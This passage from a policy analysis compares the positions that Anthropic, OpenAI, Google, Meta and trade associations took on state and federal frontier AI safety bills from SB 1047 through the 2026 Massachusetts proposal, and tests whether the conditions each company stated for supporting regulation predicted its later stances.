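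The table lists the six main changes Anthropic asked for, then the nine minor ones. The verdicts are based on comparing Anthropic's letter with the bill's final text.

| Request | What the final bill did | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Before harm, enforce only against missing protocols, false statements and imminent catastrophic risks | Limited fines to harm or imminent threats; kept court orders for any violation | Partly adopted |
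| Make the quality of the protocol a factor in judging reasonable care | Did so | Adopted |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Abolished it, but gave some of its powers to another agency | Partly adopted |
| Remove uniform pricing | Removed it | Adopted |
| Remove customer checks by computing providers | Kept them | Refused |
| Limit whistleblower rules to false statements and breaches of the protocol | Kept wider protection | Refused |
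| Expect less precise and reproducible testing plans | Moved specific tests from before training to before release; still wanted enough detail to repeat them | Partly adopted |
| Let outsiders test a model before the developer has finished assessing it | Exempted use for reasonable evaluation | Adopted |
| Remove criminal penalties and references to perjury | Removed them | Adopted |
| Exclude authorized military uses and drop the catch-all category of harm | Kept the catch-all; made a narrow exception for federal contracts | Refused |
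| Publish redacted protocols instead of filing documents with the state | Required publication, but also filing with the attorney general | Partly adopted |
| Drop whistleblower duties for contractors | Reduced them | Partly adopted |
| Treat a fine-tuned model as new only above $10 million or 10 per cent of the original cost, whichever is greater | Adopted the $10 million figure alone | Partly adopted |
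| Replace deletion of a model with secure storage | Stopped naming deletion as a remedy; did not add secure storage | Partly adopted |
| Allow 15 days to report incidents, not 72 hours | Kept 72 hours | Refused |

By this count, lawmakers adopted four requests, partly adopted seven and refused four. If a partial adoption counts as half, Anthropic got 7.5 of its 15 changes. Scored the same way, the six main requests also come to half. Some verdicts are debatable and the requests weren't equally important, but Anthropic (2024) reached much the same conclusion, telling Governor Newsom on 21 August that the amended bill was "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill".

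In one respect, the final bill was more lenient toward developers than Anthropic had asked for. Anthropic had accepted that the state should act against companies that misrepresented their protocols, even if no one had been harmed. Under the final text, a false statement that caused no harm or imminent threat would not have led to a fine based on the model's computing cost.

In its August letter, Anthropic said the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs" but added that it was "not certain of this", and it did not ask Newsom to sign. It praised the requirement for protocols and the incentive to make them effective. Its remaining worries included the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm, which it called "a vector for overreach", and the audits, because auditors would have to check whether a developer had taken "reasonable care", an open-ended legal standard. It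 thought the remaining burdens were "likely to be manageable" if the state enforced the law with restraint.

### A condition honoured, or support withheld?

On the more favourable reading, Anthropic did what it had said it would do. In July it promised to support the bill "if all of our proposed amendments are made" and warned that it "may or may not" do so if only some were. Lawmakers made about half the changes, and Anthropic, which had previously refused its support, told the governor that the bill was probably worth having. It did so five weeks before he decided, when its opinion could still affect his decision.

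The less favourable reading is that Anthropic's conditions were unlikely ever to be fully met. Its support depended on fifteen separate changes, some of them small. Wiener removed the proposed agency, the penalty of perjury and most fines for violations that had not yet hurt anyone. He said the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account, but Anthropic still did not endorse the bill. If it believed the bill would do more good than harm, it could have asked the governor to sign it.

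Anthropic could reply that passing a slightly beneficial law may still be worse than waiting for a better one. In August it warned against associating catastrophe prevention with "burdensome or illogical rules", which could discredit later efforts. This is a respectable reason for holding back, but it would have helped Wiener more if Anthropic had given it in July.

Anthropic's July promise applied only if lawmakers made every change it had requested. They didn't, so any response would have been consistent with the promise, which therefore can't show whether Anthropic's conditions were sincere. The later shift in its position is better evidence, and it suggests that they were. A company that wanted only to weaken the bill could have stayed silent after the amendments or found new objections, but Anthropic had already raised nearly all of its remaining complaints in July. A year later, it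 endorsed SB 53, a narrower successor, which also suggests sincerity. But at that point it criticised the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued" SB 1047, although in August 2024 it had called the required protocols flexible.

The five-point scale handles this badly, because Anthropic's code fell from +1 to 0 as its opinion of the bill improved.

Anthropic's 2023 position would have been little help in forecasting any of this. Amodei had wanted testing aimed at the most powerful systems, which SB 1047 provided, and had not objected to enforcement before harm. Anthropic added that objection in its July letter, much as OpenAI added its insistence on federal rules in its own letter on the bill. But lawmakers received Anthropic's conditions before the committee vote and could act on them, whereas OpenAI wrote a week before the Assembly's final vote and asked for federal rules, which state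 lawmakers could not enact.

OpenAI and Anthropic also disagreed about what a preference for federal rules implies. Writing on the same day as OpenAI, Anthropic said these risks "might be best handled at the federal level", but feared that Congress would not act in time. A forecaster therefore needs to know whether a company that prefers federal rules would still accept state ones.

### The trade associations

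The associations accepted the case for regulation in general and opposed this bill throughout. In a letter dated 22 August, *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce described "an important and appropriate role for government regulation of AI", then urged a veto if the bill passed "as drafted". The Chamber called the requirements premature and said they would duplicate federal work. It didn't say which changes would satisfy it or what would have to happen before regulation was no longer premature, so Wiener could not have learned from its endorsement how to win its support.

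A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce wrote about the bill at several stages, so we can see whether the amendments softened its opposition. In March, the coalition said it shared the goal of safe AI but thought the federal government was already dealing with the issue (California Chamber of Commerce, 2024). After the August amendments, its *Floor Alert* (California Chamber of Commerce, 2024) told Assembly members that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could repair the bill.

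When it requested a veto in September, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) agreed that "regulatory efforts to promote AI safety are critical" but again said there was "no fixing this bill". It accused Wiener of demanding "unrealistic guarantees", weeks after he had replaced the bill's reasonable assurance standard with reasonable care. Its complaints about customer checks and shutdown were fairer, because both provisions were still in the bill.

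NetChoice (2024), a technology trade association, signed a joint letter that called the catastrophic harms the bill was meant to prevent "theoretical" and the bill's costs real. An opponent who holds that view has no reason to accept any version of the bill. The Chamber of Progress and TechFreedom were among the other signatories listed in the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*. The signatories also complained that lawmakers had reduced CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster, to a feasibility study. The AI Alliance objected to the burden on open-source development.

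None of these letters changes how a member company is coded under the stricter attribution rule, but they do show that a general endorsement did little to predict a company's position on the bill. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) called protecting Californians "a laudable goal" in a letter attacking the bill, and Meta and OpenAI likewise endorsed safe development while objecting to the bill.

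### Were the objections to real defects?

Wiener replied to OpenAI that his bill "asks large AI labs to do what they've already committed to doing", as quoted in *OpenAI exec says California’s AI safety bill might slow progress*. He meant testing large models for catastrophic risks, and he was right about that commitment. Anthropic noted that the bill's protocols resembled voluntary frameworks at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and that 16 companies had promised in Seoul in May 2024 to publish such frameworks.

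The companies had not promised to accept fines, compulsory yearly audits or court orders, and they could rewrite their own frameworks whenever they liked. Wiener thought this was the reason to legislate, since nobody knew who would run the companies in five years or what profit pressures they would face. A company might reasonably keep a promise voluntarily and still object to a state official judging whether it had done so well enough.

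The bill's own supporters provided the best evidence of a real defect. In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said the bill's requirements were "not onerous" but found a problem with fine-tuning. The original developer remained responsible for a modified model until someone else had fine-tuned it with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, or 30 per cent of the computing power that made a model subject to the bill. But OpenAI had said its models' behaviour began to change after 50 to 100 training examples, which the committee put at roughly 200,000 tokens (the small pieces of text a model processes). According to leaked and possibly unreliable figures, GPT-4 was trained on 13 trillion tokens, about 65 million times as many.

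An outsider could therefore alter a model very cheaply, and its developer would still be responsible for keeping it safe. "It is not clear that this is possible," the committee wrote, and it responded by letting the state revise the thresholds from 2027. Responsibility for altered models was a serious problem for Meta, which gives its weights away, and a smaller one for OpenAI, which could control how customers fine-tuned its models.

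The August amendments helped by requiring only reasonable care and by limiting liability to harms the developer's own model had caused or materially enabled. They also introduced a drafting problem that Wiener's office almost certainly did not intend. Read literally, the final definition of a modified model covered a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which would exclude the cheap tampering the committee had described.

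The bill also had critics outside the large companies. On 19 August, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged that the amendments had added flexibility and clarity but saw "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill". Mozilla and two organizations that support open models, EleutherAI and Hugging Face, jointly wrote that they shared the bill's goals but feared it would harm open-source developers. Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI told the Los Angeles Times that the amendments were "more about optics than substance". He thought they would appease a few leading AI companies but do little for academics and open-source developers.

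These defects support Meta's objections and several of Anthropic's. They explain OpenAI's objections much less well, because OpenAI did not raise the fine-tuning threshold, the audits or the customer checks. Offering replacement text is a reasonable sign that a company objects to a defect rather than to the whole bill, and by that measure Anthropic looks the most sincere.

### The veto

The Assembly passed the amended bill by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate accepted the changes by 30 to 9, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). In May, the Senate had passed a stricter version by 32 to 1. The amendments may have kept votes that the bill would otherwise have lost to months of lobbying, but they didn't raise its Senate support above the May level.

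Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. According to Longterm Wiki's *SB 1047*, his main objection was that it regulated models by size rather than by the risk of their use. It would have covered a large model doing harmless work but not a small one used in a dangerous setting. In his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener called the veto "a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations".

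Newsom's reasoning was closest to Google's 2023 condition that lawmakers define high risk by application, which Google and Microsoft had also argued for in Brussels. The similarity doesn't show that Google persuaded him. At a symposium in May, months before the final letters arrived, Newsom had said that California should not "over regulate" or "chase a shiny object".

Newsom's veto gave less support to OpenAI's condition that regulation be federal. Longterm Wiki lists a preference for federal regulation among his reasons, but in his veto message he left open the possibility of a California-only law if Congress failed to act. He also convened a state working group on frontier models that month, according to Senator Scott Wiener's office.

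Extending the bill's duties to smaller models in risky uses would have addressed Governor Newsom's main objection, but OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic had each wanted the strictest requirements limited to the most powerful systems.

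## State laws after SB 1047: the same companies face narrower and then stricter bills

After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California passed a much lighter law, New York softened a strict bill before signing it, Illinois added compulsory audits, and the Massachusetts Senate voted for an even stricter bill. Largely the same companies took positions each time. Comparing those positions helps show which provisions matter to a company, which nobody could tell from SB 1047 alone because a company could cite any of a dozen. If a company supports one bill and opposes another that differs mainly in one provision, that provision is the most likely reason. If it supports both, it can accept the provision, whatever it said beforehand.

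According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, the California, New York and Illinois laws have almost identical definitions, requirements and enforcement, and the main addition in Illinois is the audit.

The comparison is still imperfect because the bills came months apart. In the meantime, models improved, Congress passed no comparable law, and companies had less to change for each new state law. A company that already publishes a safety framework for California has little more to do when Illinois requires the same document, so supporting a third law is weaker evidence of principle than supporting the first.

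These were all state bills, so none met the condition that rules be federal. A company that supported any of them had either waived that condition or never held it strictly.

### SB 53 and Anthropic's old list

Senator Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, was "much narrower than its predecessor", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September. It dropped SB 1047's shutdown requirement, customer checks by computing providers, and ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. It required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a safety framework, but largely let them choose the standards in it. Fines were capped at $1 million per violation, whereas SB 1047's would have risen with a model's cost.

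Wiener had also narrowed SB 53 to address its opponents' objections. Earlier drafts required independent audits from 2030, set the revenue threshold at $100 million and allowed fines of up to $10 million. They also protected contractors who reported dangers and let the attorney general adjust which developers the law covered. The last amendments are dated 5 September 2025, and Anthropic endorsed the bill three days later.

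Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 can be checked against the conditions in its July 2024 letter, written more than a year earlier. Lawmakers had refused four of Anthropic's fifteen requests on SB 1047, and SB 53 granted three of the four. It required no customer checks. It allowed 15 days to report most incidents, as Anthropic had asked, with a 24-hour limit only for imminent danger. It also dropped the catch-all category of harm and excluded lawful federal activity. The fourth request was for narrower whistleblower rules, but employees could still report substantial dangers as well as violations. Companies could be fined for failing to produce required documents, report incidents or follow their own frameworks, which was close to the pre-harm enforcement Anthropic had proposed.

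Anthropic then asked the legislature to pass the bill. This is better evidence of sincerity than anything in the SB 1047 fight, because Anthropic stated its conditions first and then supported a bill that met most of them. The bill may have required little change from Anthropic, which wrote in its letter that SB 53 would "formalize practices" that it and many competitors already followed. But the letter named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as having adopted similar practices, so the bill should have required little change from them too, and none of the three is on the committee's list of supporters.

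Anthropic still preferred federal rules. Its letter said frontier safety was "ideally addressed at the federal level" but that AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". Anthropic had told Newsom much the same thing about SB 1047 in August 2024, so the letter appears to repeat an existing position, although the Future of Life Institute treated it as a departure from the company's earlier support for state action.

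### OpenAI's request for a substitute

OpenAI sent its letter to the governor on 11 August 2025, while the legislature was still considering SB 53. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Lehane (2025), asked California to treat developers as compliant with state rules if they signed a parallel framework such as the EU's Code of Practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency.

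OpenAI had announced the week before that it would sign the Code. It had also committed to working with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests advanced models. Its proposal would therefore have let it satisfy California's requirements without doing anything new. Lehane said the aim was to avoid duplication, but the proposal went further than avoiding duplication required. Signing a code is easier than complying with it, and the Code requires developers to publish safety documents only when this is necessary for certain purposes, while SB 53 always requires it.

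SB 53 included a narrower version of the idea. California's emergency services office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute if it is at least as strict as the state's rules. A voluntary agreement with CAISI wouldn't qualify. If duplication was OpenAI's real concern, this provision should have partly addressed it.

Two other passages in the letter matter for later bills. Lehane wanted smaller developers exempted from rules that large companies could more easily bear, a concern Altman had raised in 2023. He also wrote that national bodies could carry out "safety reviews and testing that a state simply cannot do". OpenAI (2025) published the letter the next day and warned of "a patchwork of state rules", the phrase it had used against SB 1047.

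Gizmodo later wrote that OpenAI "ultimately endorsed" California's law, but OpenAI praised it only after it became law, so its August letter still scores −1.

Meta's late praise for SB 53 does not change its score of 0. xAI took no position on the bill, although Musk had supported the much stricter SB 1047 a year before. Anyone forecasting from his post about SB 1047 would have expected xAI to at least express support for SB 53.

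### The associations soften a little

The committee's list of registered opponents contains associations but none of the large AI developers. The Chamber of Progress, the Consumer Technology Association and three other groups opposed the bill outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and the Insights Association registered as "oppose unless amended". This was a softer position than the California Chamber had taken on SB 1047, when it said there was "no fixing this bill". Some groups may have softened their positions further than the list shows, because the committee warned that they might not have had time to react to amendments printed the week before.

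In a joint letter, the California Chamber, CCIA and TechNet thanked Wiener for his changes and asked for more. They wanted at least 60 days to correct violations, better protection for trade secrets, and a clear statement that developers weren't responsible for models that others had substantially modified. Google's 2023 white paper had set the first two as conditions, and TechNet, which represents Google, may have brought them to Sacramento, although most regulated businesses ask for this sort of thing.

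The three associations also objected that the bill spared smaller developers, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that a small firm could build a dangerous model. A month earlier, OpenAI had asked Newsom to exempt smaller developers. Wiener could not have satisfied both requests.

### New York: uniform also meant weaker

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, was considerably tougher than SB 53. According to the Assembly committee's comparison, it set maximum fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for repeat violations, and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

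The Future of Life Institute recorded opposition from associations linked to Meta and Google, one of which warned of conflict with federal policy. Its entry for OpenAI misleadingly lists no position. In a May 2026 Politico interview, *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy*, Lehane said that he and OpenAI's other lobbyists had been particularly successful in shaping the California and New York laws through Governors Gavin Newsom and Kathy Hochul. He thought both governors were sensitive to the risk that their states would lose some of the AI economy if the laws were too strict.

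Nathan Calvin, who worked on SB 1047 and is now at the advocacy group Encode AI, told Politico that OpenAI had weakened New York's law, largely by pressing Hochul to bring it close to California's. Calvin is hardly a neutral source, since OpenAI subpoenaed him in 2025 over his work on SB 53, but OpenAI's own chief lobbyist gives a similar account. The effect of OpenAI's pressure is harder to establish. Newsom's spokesperson denied that any one stakeholder had engineered his decisions, and Hochul's office did not comment.

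Hochul signed a version much closer to California's, though it kept the 72-hour deadline. It dropped the audit requirement, and CSIS notes that, as in California, developers only have to disclose whether they used outside evaluators.

OpenAI's lobbying fits −1, with a "late" tag because it was directed at the governor after New York's bill had passed. OpenAI asked for alignment with California's law, although its insistence on federal rules in 2024 would have led a forecaster to expect a request for a veto. This suggests that it cared more about uniformity than about which government made the rules. But California's law was also milder, so we can't tell from the New York case whether OpenAI wanted uniform rules or weaker ones.

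Anthropic's position on the RAISE Act is unclear. The Institute's summary from summer 2025 lists no position, but WIRED wrote in 2026 that Anthropic had supported the new transparency requirements in both California and New York. Both can be true if the company announced its support late in 2025. Whether it backed the strict version or the softened one depends on the date, so the pair should stay unscored until a coder finds a dated statement.

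### Illinois: the liability bill

OpenAI supported two very different Illinois bills within about a month. SB 3444 required developers to have a public safety plan and would have limited their liability for catastrophes. The rival bill, SB 3261, later became SB 315. Fortune (2026) reported in April that SB 3261 would also have made developers liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. Experts told Fortune that SB 3444 was very weak on liability and unlikely to pass.

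OpenAI confirmed its support for SB 3444 in an emailed statement quoted by PPC Land. Its spokesperson Jamie Radice said, "We support approaches like this because they focus on what ...", which Radice described as reducing serious harm from the most advanced systems while still getting the technology to people and businesses in Illinois. Anthropic opposed the bill.

By mid-May OpenAI had disavowed the liability provision, according to Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026). It said some people had taken its position "as an endorsement of a no liability framework". Radice's statement does not mention liability, so this explanation is possible. But the limit on liability was what had made the bill controversial, and if OpenAI objected to it, the company could have said so in April.

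Altman's 2023 condition that liability be shared would not have predicted OpenAI's support for SB 3444, because that condition is hard to reconcile with shielding developers from liability. Anthropic's opposition to the bill was easier to predict, since its July 2024 letter had accepted liability for developers with poor safety protocols.

The tally should exclude SB 3444, though the bill belongs in the record with a note. It contained a duty, so by a literal definition it was a binding bill that OpenAI supported and Anthropic opposed. But its appeal to developers was protection from lawsuits, and counting it without comment would make OpenAI look friendlier to regulation than Anthropic.

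### Illinois: the audit bill

While SB 315 was still before the legislature, Capitol Fax and Politico reported that both companies had endorsed it. OpenAI confirmed its support nine days after Governor Pritzker signed the bill, when Lehane (2026) wrote in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that Illinois had improved on the earlier laws by "requiring independent verification of key disclosures". He listed "independent, objective audits" among the core elements that other states should copy. Cesar Fernandez, Anthropic's head of state and local government relations, argued for going beyond the 2025 laws, telling WIRED that "transparency and self reporting are no longer sufficient" for the most powerful systems.

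Illinois is the most useful of the four states for interpreting OpenAI's request for uniform rules. If OpenAI had wanted only uniformity, it should have asked Illinois to copy California and New York, neither of which requires audits. Calvin, who had fought the company over two earlier bills and knew its record as well as almost any outsider, told Politico he would have predicted that it would push for "making Illinois the same as New York and California, without audits". OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill instead. Calvin called the endorsement a pleasant surprise and thought it might be a deliberate reset.

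Altman's 2023 testimony was a better guide to OpenAI's position on this bill than Calvin was, because Altman had asked senators for independent audits. But the testimony also suggested that OpenAI would support SB 1047, which required yearly audits and which OpenAI opposed, so it was right about one of the two bills, no better than chance.

The Illinois audit is also fairly lenient. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights explains that auditors check whether a company has followed its own framework. A developer that promises little can easily pass. The first audits are not due until 2028, and only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. OpenAI's support therefore shows that it can accept a compliance audit under state law, but not whether it would accept outsiders judging the safety of its models.

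### Massachusetts: outsiders test the models

The Massachusetts Senate took up that question in July 2026, in amendments to an economic development bill. *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) describes two kinds of review. The first is a yearly compliance check, similar to Illinois's. The second, which no US state has yet required, would have independent organizations assess a developer's models for catastrophic risk at least once every 120 days, regardless of the developer's own guidelines. They would look for the potential to kill or seriously injure at least 50 people or to cause $1 billion of property damage. The findings would be public, but the state could not use them to halt development.

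An amendment printed as the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026) would also require large developers to publish their own overall assessments of catastrophic risk. *Economic Development Bill*, a summary on state senator Will Brownsberger's website, describes independent verification as a way to check that developers comply with the new requirements.

Anthropic called the Massachusetts proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". OpenAI and Google opposed it, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* and PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. On 18 and 19 August, OpenAI wrote to the committee negotiating the bill and to Senator Barry Finegold, who sponsored the AI provisions. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations*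 (2026) reports that OpenAI wanted Massachusetts to copy Illinois.

Donnie Fowler, who runs OpenAI's state policy work, told Ryan that inconsistency between states "just means confusion". He compared Illinois's audit to a yearly car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking apart and rebuilding the engine every few months. OpenAI also argued that the reviews would delay cybersecurity models that could protect people from the dangers that concerned lawmakers. This is its most serious objection, but it needs more explanation than Fowler gave. The evaluations would not be a condition of release, so any delay would have to come from the work of supporting the evaluators or a company's reluctance to launch a model just before a bad report.

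OpenAI's August 2025 letter predicted its opposition fairly well. The letter said that states could not do the most sophisticated testing, although the bill's evaluators would be independent organizations, not state officials. In July 2026, nine days before the Senate vote, Lehane wrote that states should not be asked to "conduct highly technical reviews that are better handled by federal experts". That statement is weaker evidence because it may have been aimed at Massachusetts, where the idea was already circulating.

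Altman's 2023 testimony suggests the opposite, because the Massachusetts proposal comes closer to the tests and audits he requested than any other state bill after SB 1047. The main difference is that he wanted a federal agency in charge. Comparing Illinois and Massachusetts shows fairly precisely what OpenAI would accept in 2026. It accepted state law and outside auditors, but not frequent outside evaluation of the models themselves under state law.

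In Massachusetts, Anthropic dropped its earlier reservation about the open-ended judgments that SB 1047 would have left to auditors. Evaluators there would assess a model's potential for catastrophe independently of the developer's framework, so they would have at least as much discretion as SB 1047's auditors. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 just after Wiener removed the bill's audit requirement. Amodei's 2023 request for testing of the most powerful systems predicted the company's position in Massachusetts better than its more detailed 2024 letters did.

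Google's opposition is consistent with its white paper, which proposed letting internal experts do risk assessments and tying high risk to a system's application. This is one of the few times since SB 1047 that reporters have named Google itself, rather than an association, as an opponent of a state frontier bill.

The associations opposed even requirements much weaker than the 120-day evaluations. On 1 July, CCIA and the Software and Information Industry Association (SIIA) opposed an earlier version that required only a yearly compliance audit (CCIA and SIIA, 2026). They said they supported "thoughtful and workable approaches" to AI governance, but that no credible body of auditors, standards or licences existed yet. They wanted the state to study the question first, as Virginia and Connecticut had decided to do. They used the same sentence about thoughtful and workable approaches when they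 opposed a similar amendment in the House (CCIA and SIIA, 2026).

The associations' condition about auditors is easier to check than most, because it depends on something that could come to exist. But it may be hard to satisfy, because few firms will train AI auditors before a law creates customers for them. Their concern for startups is weaker, because the audit applied only to large frontier developers. The associations were also resisting roughly the kind of audit that OpenAI had just endorsed in Illinois, which is another reason not to attribute an association's letter to every large developer.

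The proposal's fate is still undecided. According to *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026), the House passed its version of the economic development bill by 148 votes to 2 without any frontier AI provisions, and negotiators from both chambers have had the bill since 30 July. They were still talking in early December, and the bill dies if they don't agree by the end of the session on 5 January 2027. The negotiators include Finegold and Aaron Michlewitz, who chairs the House budget committee and received the second CCIA and SIIA letter. Michlewitz has said that lawmakers might not finish all twelve of the bills in such talks, so if the AI provisions fail, that won't show that the companies' opposition was the cause.

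### The two declared strategies

By mid-2026 both companies had said publicly what they wanted from the states. Lehane calls OpenAI's plan "reverse federalism", in which large states pass similar laws until they form a de facto national standard that Congress can then adopt. He told Politico that the model was data privacy, where the industry secured near-identical state laws while Congress passed nothing. Privacy advocates widely regarded those laws as giveaways to the industry, partly because they stopped people from suing, but Lehane says the AI laws are meant to be relatively strong. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, OpenAI's June 2026 federal blueprint would write the three state laws into national legislation.

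Lehane said OpenAI had changed its approach because California and New York were going to regulate anyway, so the only question was "what kind" of rules they would adopt. His explanation implies that OpenAI supports state laws because it can't prevent them, so a forecaster should expect less support where a bill can still be stopped.

Anthropic wants each state to go further than the last. Tokmakov (2026), in *The State AI Law War*, a lawyer's commentary on a Politico report from July, calls this a ratchet and traces it from SB 53 through New York and Illinois to Massachusetts. His account is secondhand and gives Illinois's threshold for property damage as $1 million, whereas CSIS puts it at more than $1 billion in every current US bill. But Fernandez's statements to WIRED support his general claim. Anthropic has also asked Congress not to block state laws unless there is a "rigorous" federal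 one, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald.

These strategies are much easier to test than a call for sensible regulation. Taken literally, they mean OpenAI should support a new bill that is about as strict as the toughest state law already in force or signed, and Anthropic should support one that is stricter. Strictness has no unit, but researchers coding the bills could agree on whether one adds a duty that another lacks.

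Anthropic's rule fits the state bills on which it has a clear position, although none was strict enough to show where the company would stop supporting them. OpenAI's rule fits New York and Massachusetts but fails on Illinois, where the company supported a bill stricter than the rule allows (s > m). Lehane added audits to his list of core elements only after that. If the list can grow each time OpenAI accepts a stricter law, the alignment condition will always seem to match what the company did. Massachusetts could provide a test, because if the evaluations become law there, OpenAI will have to decide whether the next state should match Massachusetts or Illinois.

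The table leaves out the federal condition, since every bill breached it, and uses the strict rule for attributing associations' positions.

| Bill | Company | Earlier condition or request, and whether the bill met it | Position taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Anthropic | Most of its July 2024 requests: met | Support (+2) |
| SB 53 | OpenAI | Signing an EU or federal framework should suffice: breached | Asked the governor for changes (−1) |
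| SB 53 | Google | Chance to cure violations: breached. Trade-secret protection: largely met | Silent (0); TechNet opposed unless amended |
| SB 53 | Meta | Freedom to release model weights: met, as no licence required | Favourable comment after the final vote (0, late) |
| SB 53 | xAI | None beyond Musk's general support for regulation | Silent (0) |
| RAISE Act | OpenAI | Uniform rules: breached until the governor's changes | Pressed for alignment with California (−1, late) |
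| RAISE Act | Anthropic | Rules aimed at the most powerful systems: met | Support reported without a date (unscored) |
| RAISE Act | Google and Meta | High risk defined by application (Google): breached. Freedom to release weights (Meta): unclear | Silent (0); associations opposed |
| Illinois SB 3444 | OpenAI | Shared liability: breached | Support, then disavowed the liability provision (outside the tally) |
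| Illinois SB 3444 | Anthropic | Developers share liability if a poor protocol contributed: breached | Opposed (outside the tally) |
| Illinois SB 315 | OpenAI | Independent audits: met. Same rules as other states: breached | Support (+2) |
| Illinois SB 315 | Anthropic | Rules aimed at the most powerful systems: met | Support (+2) |
| Massachusetts proposal | OpenAI | Technical reviews left to federal experts: arguably breached. Same rules as other states: breached | Wanted Illinois's model instead (−1) |
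| Massachusetts proposal | Google | High risk defined by application, with internal assessors allowed: breached | Opposed (−1 or −2, depending on its terms) |
| Massachusetts proposal | Anthropic | Testing of the most powerful systems: met | Support (+2) |

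## Federal comment letters, preemption and the federal bills

No state bill could meet the condition that AI rules be federal, so federal proposals are a better test of whether companies were sincere. A company that wants a federal law should ask for federal requirements when officials invite suggestions, and should support a federal bill that meets its other conditions. It should also be reluctant to have Congress block state laws without replacing them.

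### Comment letters from 2023 and 2025

In April 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, asked the public how to hold AI developers accountable, for example through audits. Companies replied that June. In early 2025 the Trump administration asked for suggestions on its AI Action Plan, which was meant to keep the United States ahead in AI. Companies replied in March.

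The table compares their main requests. For Microsoft and Meta, the 2023 column uses Smith's blueprint and Meta's defence of open models.

| Company | Asked for in 2023 | Dropped by March 2025 | Added in March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Registration and licensing of future, highly capable models | Licensing | Preemption of state laws for companies that cooperate voluntarily with the government; freedom to train on copyrighted work |
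| Google | Existing regulators, guided by a central standards agency | Little | Preemption of state rules on frontier models; less liability for customers' misuse; copyright exceptions |
| Microsoft | Licences for highly capable models and their data centres | Licensing, as a priority | Electricity, workforce skills, easier exports |
| Anthropic | Reports of large training runs; compulsory outside testing before release | Both duties | More federal capacity to test models; tighter controls on chip exports; electricity |
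| Meta | Freedom to release model weights | Nothing | Open models as a way to compete with China; freedom to train on public data |

This comparison is limited because the government had asked two different questions. A company will naturally discuss audits when officials ask about accountability, and power stations when they ask about staying ahead. President Trump had also revoked his predecessor's main order on AI safety, so a request for licensing had little chance of success. A company's additions in 2025 are therefore better evidence of its views than its omissions.

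In 2025 Anthropic no longer asked for compulsory outside testing in its letters, but a year later it supported audits in Illinois and outside evaluations in Massachusetts. A forecaster might have mistaken the omission for a loss of interest.

OpenAI replaced its earlier suggestion of a binding duty with a voluntary arrangement. In 2023 it told the NTIA that developers might need a licence to build models more capable than those already shown to be safe, as companies do in aviation and drug manufacturing. In OpenAI's March 2025 letter, Lehane instead proposed a voluntary partnership in which companies would share what they knew with the federal government and in return get relief from state AI bills, of which OpenAI had counted 781 that year. OpenAI still wanted the federal government in charge, as it had when it opposed SB 1047.

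Google's position changed the least. It told the NTIA, as it had said in its white paper, that it preferred existing regulators to a "Department of AI", and it kept that preference in 2025. Its new request for preemption covered only frontier models, and Google didn't specify what enforceable duties should replace the state rules.

Altman testified in the Senate again on 8 May 2025. Senator Ted Cruz, who chaired the hearing, asked how harmful it would be for the United States to copy the EU with a burdensome system of prior approval. Altman said it would be "disastrous", although the licence he had proposed two years earlier was also a form of prior approval. Cruz's question was loaded, and the AI Act has no such system for general-purpose models, so Altman could have rejected Cruz's version and still wanted a narrower one. He didn't propose one, but said it was hard to imagine complying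 with 50 sets of state rules and asked for a single federal framework with a light touch.

A coder can check whether a bill meets the request for a single framework, but "light touch" could describe many different bills. The 2023 request for licensing should stay in the record with an end date, because anyone who used it to predict OpenAI's view of a licensing bill after this hearing would probably be wrong.

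### The moratorium

Two weeks after the hearing, the House passed a budget bill containing the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The Financial Times then reported that lobbyists acting for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging senators to pass the moratorium. None of the four companies is known to have asked for binding federal duties in exchange. The Senate removed the moratorium from the bill on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

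OpenAI's position was vaguer. When a senator raised a ten-year "learning period" for the states, Altman replied that he wasn't sure what it meant but that one light-touch federal approach sounded great. He was supporting preemption in general rather than the moratorium itself.

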